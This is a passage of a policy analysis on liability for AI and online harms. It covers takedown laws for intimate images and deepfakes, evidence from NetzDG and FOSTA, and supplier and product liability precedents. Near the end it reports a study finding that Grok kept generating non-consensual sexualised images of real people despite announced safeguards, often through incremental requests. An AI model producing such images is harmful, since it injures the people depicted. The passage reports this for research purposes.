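Copyright notices are a poor tool for most victims. The photographer normally owns the copyright, so a woman cannot use a notice against a picture that somebody else took. X also forwards the claimant's name and address to the person who posted the picture, who may be the person she most wants to keep them from. *A Law of One's Own* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls the DMCA one of the most powerful tools for getting intimate images removed, but objects that its purpose is to protect copyright holders.

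The experiment is a good argument for giving victims a right that hosts cannot safely ignore. It does not answer Hugenholtz's objection to Denmark's decision to put its likeness right in the Copyright Act, which he considers the wrong place for it. X was apparently responding to the legal risk, and Denmark could create that risk with any law that made the imitation illegal, because the Digital Services Act's notice procedure covers every kind of illegal content. Hosts might process Danish likeness reports faster if they sent them to their copyright teams, but nobody seems to have tested this.

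### X and other platforms under the 48-hour rule

Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has given American victims a right of this kind for intimate images, including deepfakes, even if they don't own the copyright. X's app now has an option to report material under the Act, and Dallas Express' *Take It Down Act Enforced* describes X directing its users to the new tools. Qiwei Li, who led the experiment, says in Hindi's *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online* (2026) that X responds to "legal pressure, not to their own stated policies". If that is right, the new option should work much better than the old form, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment.

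There is better evidence on whether platforms built the forms. The news outlet Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms three times in the week before the deadline. By 19 May it had found some way to report sexual deepfakes on all except Apple's App Store. Some forms were hard to use. Bluesky accepted reports only from people with an account, and none of the options in Snap's app mentioned deepfakes. Roblox told Indicator its tool would start on the day of the deadline, which suggests the deadline had some effect, but Meta said it had already been complying for months.

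A form is only useful if victims can find it and someone acts on the report. Indicator also cites a Cornell Tech student's review, which found that ads for paid removal services can push the official forms down the search results. Li points out that victims still have to search for the pictures, document them, report them and start again when they reappear on another site.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began enforcing the rule at once. According to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), the FTC wrote to at least 15 leading companies on 11 May, opened a complaints website on 19 May and sent a dozen warning letters the next day. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, so a platform that ignored 100 valid requests could owe $5.3 million. In September, the FTC was still inviting victims to report platforms that had missed the 48-hour limit, according to its *How to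 report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

It is unclear how many complaints the FTC has received or whether it has penalised anyone. In Axios's *What's next for the nation's first AI deepfakes law* (2026), advocates said strong compliance would take court cases. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* asked companies to add Take It Down requests to their transparency reports. Until companies publish how many requests they receive and reject, outsiders cannot calculate how often the rule works or how often people abuse it.

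### Removal of lawful material

Li and colleagues' experiment also shows how easily a false copyright notice can succeed. The women were fictional, the researchers picked their addresses at random, and a purely AI-generated picture may have no copyright owner in the United States. X removed the pictures anyway. Since X allows adult nudity and the pictures showed no real person, it arguably took down 25 lawful posts.

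Urban, Karaganis and Schofield measured faulty notices on a much larger scale in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016). They drew a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests sent over six months in 2013, nearly all of them to Google's web search. In the sample, 4.2 percent of requests targeted material that clearly did not match the copyrighted work, which would be about 4.5 million requests in the full set. There was some question about the validity of nearly 30 percent of the sample, for example because the use might have been legal.

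These figures count faulty requests, not wrongful removals, because Google could refuse a request. Most of the requests came from automated systems working for large copyright holders, so the percentages are weak evidence about reports that victims write themselves. The share with problems was higher in a smaller sample of notices, mostly from individuals and small businesses.

Some people deliberately send false notices. Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story* (2026) describes one that got a news article about a search-marketing firm briefly removed. Montti's *Google's DMCA Crisis Is Disrupting The Web. It Will Only Get Worse* (2026) reports that bad actors are getting legitimate pages removed in the same way. Both are press accounts, and neither establishes how common the practice is.

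The 48-hour rule could produce more mistakes than copyright notices do. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the rule's short deadline, large fines and immunity for good-faith mistakes create a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. She is particularly worried about trans people, sex workers whose pictures are consensual, and political speech.

Suppose a platform loses $50 in goodwill and advertising when it removes a lawful post. If it expects to pay the full $53,088 for wrongly refusing a valid request, it should remove a post even when there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the request is valid. If the FTC penalises just one wrongful refusal in 100, the platform should remove the post when the chance is above roughly 9 percent. Weak enforcement therefore protects some lawful posts, but it also leads platforms to refuse some victims' valid requests.

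The EU has far more data, but researchers cannot use it to answer the question. Online platforms must submit a record of each moderation decision to the Transparency Database, which the European Commission launched in September 2023. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) contrasts these daily records of single decisions with the totals in platforms' periodic reports. Each record states what the platform restricted, on what ground, and whether it used automation. It does not include the post, so researchers can count removals but cannot check whether the removed material was lawful.

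The records are also unreliable. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci studied 353 million of them, submitted by eight large social media platforms in the database's first 100 days. They found that a considerable share of the data was inconsistent, and that X had the most inconsistencies. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes that several studies have found large differences in what platforms submit. If one platform reports ten times as many removals as another, it may have more illegal material, stricter moderators or a different way of counting. The database opened just after the largest platforms became subject to the Act, so there is no earlier period to compare it with.

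### Whether victims suffer less harm

Fast removal helps only if it happens before most people have seen the material. Li and colleagues cite research showing that online content typically peaks within 30 hours. Suppose half of a video's remaining viewers see it every 12 hours. Removing it two hours after posting would prevent 89 percent of the views, compared with 31 percent after 20 hours and only 6 percent after 48 hours. The 48 hours start when the victim requests removal, not when the video is posted, so the real figure could be lower.

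*Audit of takedown delays across social media* (2025) used the EU's database to measure how long platforms took to remove illegal content, then simulated how such content spreads. In the simulation, removal within hours considerably reduced people's exposure to the content, while slower removal had little effect. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions about how people share posts.

The best evidence that host liability can reduce harm outside the internet comes from Germany. A 2017 law known as NetzDG required large social networks to remove clearly illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, with fines of up to €50 million for systematic failures. Andres and Slivko compared tweets from Germany with tweets from Austria, which had no such law at the time. After the law took effect, German tweets about migration became less hateful relative to Austrian ones, and fewer were hateful.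 Tweets on other subjects did not change.

Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz compared hate crimes against refugees, before and after the law, in German towns where many people followed the far-right AfD party on Facebook and in towns where few did. Hate crimes fell by about 1 percent more for each additional standard deviation of exposure to far-right social media.

This effect is small, and it is a difference between towns, not the law's total effect on Germany. Something else may have changed in the more exposed towns at the same time. Neither study counted the lawful posts that platforms removed. The result is also hard to apply to deepfakes, because hateful posts presumably contribute to violence by influencing many readers over months, while a fake confession can get a nurse fired after a single viewing.

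NetzDG was also hard to enforce against uncooperative hosts. In 2022, German authorities fined Telegram €5.125 million for lacking proper reporting channels and a legal representative in Germany, according to a source cited in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026).

American experience with sex trafficking is less encouraging. FOSTA, the 2018 law that added Section 230's trafficking exception, also made it a crime to run a website that promotes prostitution. Two large sex-advertising websites closed within weeks of its passage. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) summarises a 2022 study of the aftermath by Zeng, Danaher and Smith. The study found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women, and within months advertisements and visits to sites outside American jurisdiction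 had risen significantly.

In 2021, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that prosecutors had charged FOSTA's new crime only once. It also found that the move to foreign websites had made it harder for investigators to gather evidence. The closures may therefore have deprived the police of some information without protecting many victims. FOSTA was not the only cause, since the FBI had seized Backpage, the largest of these sites, under older laws.

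Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro ask whether the Take It Down Act had a similar effect on sexual deepfakes. The US House passed the bill on 28 April 2025, and a week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for them, shut down after losing a service provider. The researchers counted weekly posts on three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025. To estimate what would have happened otherwise, they combined other pornographic sections of the same forums into a mix that had followed the same trend before the vote.

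| Section of the forum | Weekly posts above or below the estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | 0.037 |
| Website B, AI-generated | +103 | 0.020 |
| Website B, fakes | +17 | 0.535 |
| Website B, celebrities | −65 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | 0.100 |

The p-value is the share of sections, including the one tested, that departed from their own estimates at least as far as the tested section did, adjusted for how well each estimate fitted before the vote. For 4chan it could not be below 0.1 because there were only ten sections to compare. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's requests section, 86 percent asked someone to make a sexual deepfake. The targets were often the posters' girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

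Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the bill and the shutdown mainly moved activity to other sites, but this explains only part of the growth. MrDeepfakes had about 49,000 posts over seven years, or roughly 134 a week, while Website A alone gained 737 a week. Posts on the two sites are not quite comparable, but much of the increase was probably new activity. AI tools were also improving quickly, which would have increased deepfakes more than ordinary pornography even without the bill. The rise on Website A began in March, before the vote, when British rules for online platforms were also taking effect.

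The study is weak evidence against the 48-hour rule in particular, because its data end more than seven months before platforms had to comply. It shows that announcing a law did not deter people from using these forums, and it found no sign that the forums were removing material. A host that ignores the law, or that regulators cannot reach, may attract the users whom careful hosts turn away.

### Whether model makers changed anything

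No study appears to show that pressure on hosts has changed how developers train or protect their models. The research on NetzDG, FOSTA, the Digital Services Act and the Take It Down Act measured posts, removals, website traffic or crimes, but not whether a model became more likely to refuse a harmful request.

The FTC's warning letters show why a rule for hosts may have little effect on models. The FTC sent them to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, warning that the companies appeared to be breaking the law because they had no process for victims to request removal. A company could fix that by adding a request form while continuing to make the pictures.

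Model-sharing websites are closer to the developers. Civitai, the largest source of the deepfake models mentioned earlier, changed its policies in 2025, and Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro think it did so because it expected more scrutiny. When mainstream payment companies withdrew, it turned to cryptocurrency. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that people had downloaded such models almost 15 million times, and that 96 percent of the roughly 2,000 it examined in detail were of women. The sites' terms already appeared to forbid sexual deepfakes, but enforcement was poor. A new policy therefore does not prove that there are fewer deepfake models, and it does not change the general image models people adapt to make them.

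Pressure on a host should be most likely to change a model when the host and the developer belong to the same business, as X and Grok's developer, xAI, do. For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March 2026, after xAI said it had introduced strict safeguards. Grok had generated a picture in about 50,000 of the conversations. Using an AI model and human checks, the researchers estimated that about 3 percent of those 50,000 produced a sexualised image of a real person without consent.

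The researchers could not retrieve the images in another 1,436 conversations, perhaps because users or X had deleted them. If all of those were abusive too, the share would be almost 6 percent. Nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals. Users often asked for small changes, such as more revealing clothes or a different pose, so a filter that blocks only requests for nudity would miss many of them.

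The abuse continued after X and xAI had come under heavy pressure. It may have become much rarer, but the two estimates are not comparable, because the earlier figure of three million images was a total and this one is a share of a sample. Even if Grok improved, X's duties as a host would be only one possible cause, alongside public anger, lawsuits and the threat of bans on the tool itself.

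## What upstream liability has done to safety and innovation

Liability can lead a manufacturer or its supplier to make a product safer, or to stop selling it. The chatbot lawsuits are too recent to show which effect is stronger for AI, but medical devices and small aircraft have a much longer record.

### When lawsuits reached a supplier

The closest parallel to suing a model developer over another company's app is a series of lawsuits against the chemical company DuPont in the 1990s. A much smaller company, Vitek, made jaw implants from a DuPont polymer. Surgeons found that the implants were breaking up and patients were losing bone. Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990, so patients sued DuPont.

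Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, studied how this affected the development of other implants. The figures here come from their 2019 draft. DuPont faced 651 lawsuits and won every case that went to trial, but the process took ten years and cost it more than $40 million. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of DuPont's material, so the company would have had to supply material for about 800 million implants to take in $40 million.

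Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits. DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

Galasso and Luo compared American patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants because the failures of those implants could themselves have discouraged new work. After 1990, patenting of the remaining implants fell by 36 percent relative to other devices. Applications to sell new high-risk implants fell by about half in a similar comparison. The suppliers' patenting of polymers did not fall.

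Two further checks suggest that the loss of supplies was an important cause. Implant patenting fell at American firms relative to foreign firms, which could more easily buy materials from suppliers abroad. The number of implant operations did not fall noticeably, so weaker demand is an unlikely explanation. The decline included patents that later inventors cited frequently as well as obscure ones, which means the industry lost good ideas as well as bad ones. Galasso and Luo estimate the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, but their estimate does not fully account for the injuries those devices might have caused.

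Their model shows why a supplier might leave a market instead of raising its price. Suppose 100 app companies each want one licence for an AI model, and the most each would pay varies evenly from 0 to 100. The developer's only cost is the liability it expects from each licence.

| Expected liability per licence | Most profitable price | Licences sold | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |
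| 50 | 75 | 25 | 625 |
| 80 | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | None | 0 | 0 |

When expected liability reaches 100, no price the developer could charge would cover it. If the developer cannot tell safe apps from dangerous ones, it stops supplying even the safest. A developer that has to charge the same price in every market would leave even sooner, because a higher price would drive away customers elsewhere.

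Galasso and Luo say this could happen in AI, because start-ups may go bankrupt and harm is hard to predict. But a model has far more influence on a chatbot's behaviour than a polymer has on an implant's design. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also watch for problems and fix them. Liability is therefore more likely to improve an AI model than it was to improve DuPont's polymer.

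The developer also has more to lose by leaving, since selling access to its model may be its main business. It would more likely drop a small, risky group of customers, such as companion apps for teenagers. That would be a serious loss if those apps did a lot of good, as many implants do. But the nurse would be better off if a developer stopped supplying apps designed to fake real people.

### The law that shielded suppliers

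Congress responded to the implant shortage with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. The Act lets a supplier seek early dismissal of a case if it took no part in designing, testing or producing the implant and its material was not defective. By 2016, suppliers had relied on the Act in five cases and won all of them.

Four or five years after the Act, implant patenting had returned to its earlier level relative to other devices. Galasso and Luo treat this as only suggestive evidence of the Act's effect, because implant makers had also found new materials and promised to cover their suppliers' losses. Patenting did not rise above its old level afterwards, so the missing inventions were probably lost rather than delayed.

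A similar law for AI developers would be harder to apply. Whether a polymer is defective is usually a separate question from whether someone used it badly in an implant. In the teenager's case, the main dispute might be whether the model was defective because it followed the app's instructions to play a devoted partner. A court could not then dismiss the case early without deciding much of it.

Like the Florida ruling on Google's role in Character.AI, the shield could discourage developers from helping app companies make their products safer. A developer that helped an app company design safeguards for teenagers might lose its protection, while one that sold access without asking how it would be used would keep it. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by specifying that safety advice does not count as taking part in the design.

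### Lawsuits against manufacturers

DuPont had not made the product that failed. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) studies lawsuits against companies that had made the products at issue. Its 2024 draft covers 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. During a large group of lawsuits, which lasted about seven years on average, a firm was about 40 percent less likely to seek approval for a new product of the same type. That likelihood recovered soon after the litigation ended.

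Competitors selling the same type of device also slowed down, by about half as much. Other types of device were unaffected, and the sued firms' patenting did not fall. The effect was much milder than the one for implants because a manufacturer with many products can keep working on the others, whereas an implant maker can hardly work without materials.

Legal caution may explain some of the delay. Plaintiffs can use a new design as evidence that the old one was defective, so lawyers advise firms to think carefully before changing a product during a lawsuit. If chatbot companies followed that advice, a dangerous feature could stay in use for years. But they probably have stronger reasons to act than medical device makers, because software is quicker to change and each further injury could bring another lawsuit. The EU's Product Liability Directive also makes changes less risky, because releasing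 a safer version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective.

Litigation seems to have made new medical devices safer. Firms put a larger share of their patenting into safety while the lawsuits lasted, and the products they introduced during and after that time led to fewer deaths and injuries. Both measures are rough, because Galasso and Luo identified safety patents by words such as "safe" and "failure" in the title or abstract and did not know how many patients used each device. The lower number of injuries could partly reflect fewer patients using the devices.

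The same draft shows how much lawsuits depend on public information. Between 1999 and 2019, the Food and Drug Administration let some medical device manufacturers report problems to an unpublished database, which received 5.8 million reports. Devices with more public reports were more likely to face litigation, but hidden reports made no difference. The incident reports required by the EU's AI Act will therefore do little to help victims discover that they have a claim if regulators keep the reports confidential.

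Federal approval can reduce lawsuits too. In 2008, the Supreme Court ruled that medical devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review were exempt from state liability claims over what the FDA had reviewed. Litigation over those devices then fell relative to litigation over other risky devices, and the remaining lawsuits were no longer associated with fewer new products. Dean Ball's proposal to protect certified AI developers from some lawsuits is similar, but it would rely on private certifiers, so the FDA's record is weak evidence that the proposal would keep models safe.

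### Liability and research spending

Liability can increase research if companies respond by looking for safer designs. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared large American manufacturers in the 1980s. Liability costs at the sample's average level raised research spending relative to firm size by 15 percent, so a firm that would otherwise have spent 4 percent of its sales on research would spend 4.6 percent. Low and moderate liability costs increased research spending, but very high costs reduced it.

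This may explain why the implant suppliers behaved differently. DuPont's legal costs were thousands of times its income from jaw implants, far beyond the point where more research could pay. A large AI developer facing occasional injury claims is more likely to be in the range where liability encourages research, though a single disaster could push it out.

The study is a limited guide to AI. It compared different firms at a single point in time, and firms with complicated products may do more research and face more lawsuits without one causing the other. Research spending is also a poor measure of safety at an AI company, where most of it could go into making models more capable.

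Liability for the people who use a technology can also affect its makers. In an earlier study, which they summarise in the implant paper, Galasso and Luo found that patenting of medical devices fell in states that reduced doctors' liability for malpractice. Doctors who expect lawsuits apparently want devices that lower the risk of injury, and manufacturers develop them. A clinic liable for its chatbot's advice might similarly pay more for a reliable model, but only if it can tell which models are reliable, as a doctor often can with a familiar device.

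### Small aircraft after 1994

Before 1994, American manufacturers could be sued over small planes they had built decades earlier. The General Aviation Revitalization Act ended product liability for planes with fewer than 20 seats once they were 18 years old. According to Helland and Tabarrok's 2008 draft, the act immediately affected about 65 percent of planes that size. Lawsuits against a typical manufacturer fell from as many as 900 a year in the early 1980s to 80 in 2001, and companies that had left the business returned.

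In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Helland and Tabarrok used the age limit to study how owners and pilots responded to losing the right to sue. A manufacturer cannot redesign a plane when it turns 18, so a sudden change at that age should come from the people who fly it. They found that losing the right to sue was associated with a fall of about 13.6 percent in the probability of an accident, a figure Tabarrok gives in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). Owners flew these planes less often, especially at night, and pilots were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

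The result supports Shavell's point that compensation can make victims less careful. For AI, this applies best to a business that can check what it gets, such as the firm that relies on a chatbot for tax advice. It has little bearing on the nurse, who never used the app, or on a teenager in crisis, who is unlikely to behave differently because his family can no longer sue. The study also cannot show how removing liability would affect the design of new products, since manufacturers had built all the exempt planes long before.

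Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, studied the decades before the Act took full effect. Manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775 percent between 1976 and 1986, and Nelson and Drews blame this rise for a 90 percent fall in sales of new small planes. People kept flying old ones instead. Nelson and Drews estimate that the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25 to 35 percent between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led some people to buy homebuilt planes, which crash more often.

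Liability is unlikely to account for the whole fall in sales, but people could make a similar switch with AI. If strict liability makes an image model with strong safeguards expensive, some customers will use an old open-weight model or one with its filter removed.

### Whether more liability brings more safety

Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argued that product liability may cost more than it is worth for many widely sold products. A company already has reasons to be careful, because customers avoid dangerous products and regulators set safety rules. Tylenol's share of its market fell from 35 percent to 5 percent after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982. The safety benefit of liability is therefore limited to the precautions that companies would not have taken anyway.

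They reviewed studies of three products in periods when liability increased sharply.

| Product | Growth in liability | What happened to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Small aircraft | Industry's liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986 | Fatal accident rate kept falling, but more slowly than before |
| Cars | Liability grew between 1950 and 1988 | No detectable effect on deaths |
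| A childhood vaccine (diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus) | Lawsuits rose from 2 a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87 | Vaccine did not change |

In *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied that these studies were few and weak. Aircraft and vaccines are also unusual products, because a plane has to stay in the air to be useful and biology limits how a company can redesign a vaccine. More importantly, the studies tested a move from ordinary negligence to stricter liability and did not measure how safe products would be if injured customers could not sue at all.

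Goldberg and Zipursky also doubted that markets and regulators would work as well without lawsuits, which often bring dangers to public attention. Customers can take years to notice a danger on their own. Defective Firestone tyres probably killed several hundred people before the company recalled them. In a 1983 interview study, executives at large firms said liability influenced their designs more than regulation or reputation did, though it often gave them no clear idea of what to change.

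In *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell replied that they had never proposed abolishing liability for all widely sold products. They said their critics had cited no study showing that product liability reduced accident rates, and had ignored its costs. They estimated that the system's legal costs are about as large as the payments victims receive, and compared it to a cash machine that charges $100 for every $100 withdrawn.

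In the earlier example of the image model, how much those legal costs matter depends on whether the developer would have built the filter without liability. The filter costs 150 and leaves 200 of harm. If victims recover that 200 and the legal costs are another 200, the total is 550, still well below the 1,000 of harm without a filter. But if fear of bad publicity would have led the developer to build the filter anyway, the total without liability would be 350. Liability would then add 200 in legal costs and no safety, although the victims would receive their 200.

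Regulators probably put less pressure on chatbots and video apps than on aircraft or vaccines, so liability has more room to improve them. Customers are also unlikely to punish a company for harm they cannot trace to it, such as a deepfake that any of several apps could have made. But a court may know no more than customers do about which safeguard would have worked. *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, a review published by the Cato Institute, adds that courts may judge new kinds of risk more harshly than familiar ones, which could keep a new product off the market even when it is safer overall.

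Polinsky and Shavell think the case for liability is stronger when a company injures strangers, because strangers cannot take their business elsewhere. By this reasoning, the nurse should have a better claim against the companies than the teenager, who was a customer. The law mostly favors the teenager, because it compensates his bodily injury more readily than her lost salary.

### Chatbot companies and deepfake tools

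A safety change that follows a lawsuit may have another cause. In the 1970s, people died when fuel tanks in the Ford Pinto exploded after collisions. Ford altered the tank, even though plaintiffs might have treated the change as an admission of guilt. Polinsky and Shavell describe a study of car safety in which John Graham concluded that Ford acted mainly because of bad publicity and pressure from regulators. Each improvement he examined could have happened without lawsuits, but lawsuits sometimes made it happen sooner.

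OpenAI and Character.AI have faced the same mix of pressures. Families began suing OpenAI in August 2025. Their lawsuits overlapped with California's law on companion chatbots, and state attorneys general later filed suits too. News coverage of the deaths alone could have driven away parents and business customers. Character.AI was also losing money, so it had financial reasons to change its service. The order of events does not show which of these pressures led the companies to make changes.

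A better test would run the same simulated conversations on several companies' chatbots before and after one of the companies is sued. Even this test could understate the effect, because competitors may respond to the same lawsuit, as the device makers did. Suppose dangerous replies fell by 40 percent at the company that was sued and by 20 percent at a competitor that feared being next. Comparing the two companies would attribute only half of the first company's improvement to the lawsuit, and none of the second's.

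Suppliers have sometimes acted against deepfakes faster than courts. A service provider dropped MrDeepfakes, and mainstream payment companies dropped Civitai. MrDeepfakes closed a week after the House vote on the Take It Down Act, but it is unclear from the timing whether the provider was worried about liability, its reputation or something else.

These withdrawals resemble DuPont's, except that the downstream business was itself the problem. The effect of each withdrawal depended on how easily the business or its customers could find a substitute. Many implant makers had nowhere else to buy their materials, whereas Civitai could turn to cryptocurrency and MrDeepfakes' users could move to other forums.

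People can also keep using deepfake models they downloaded before a site deleted them. The count of almost 15 million downloads shows that liability for the main AI companies would leave a large supply of tools untouched. It does not measure how much abuse resulted, since one person may never use a download and another may make thousands of pictures with it.

The main companies' products can still cause large-scale harm, as Grok's sexualised images showed. Running a downloaded model takes more effort and technical skill than asking Grok for a picture. Safeguards on popular services should therefore stop many casual users, even if someone as determined as the man who faked the nurse's confession can find another tool.
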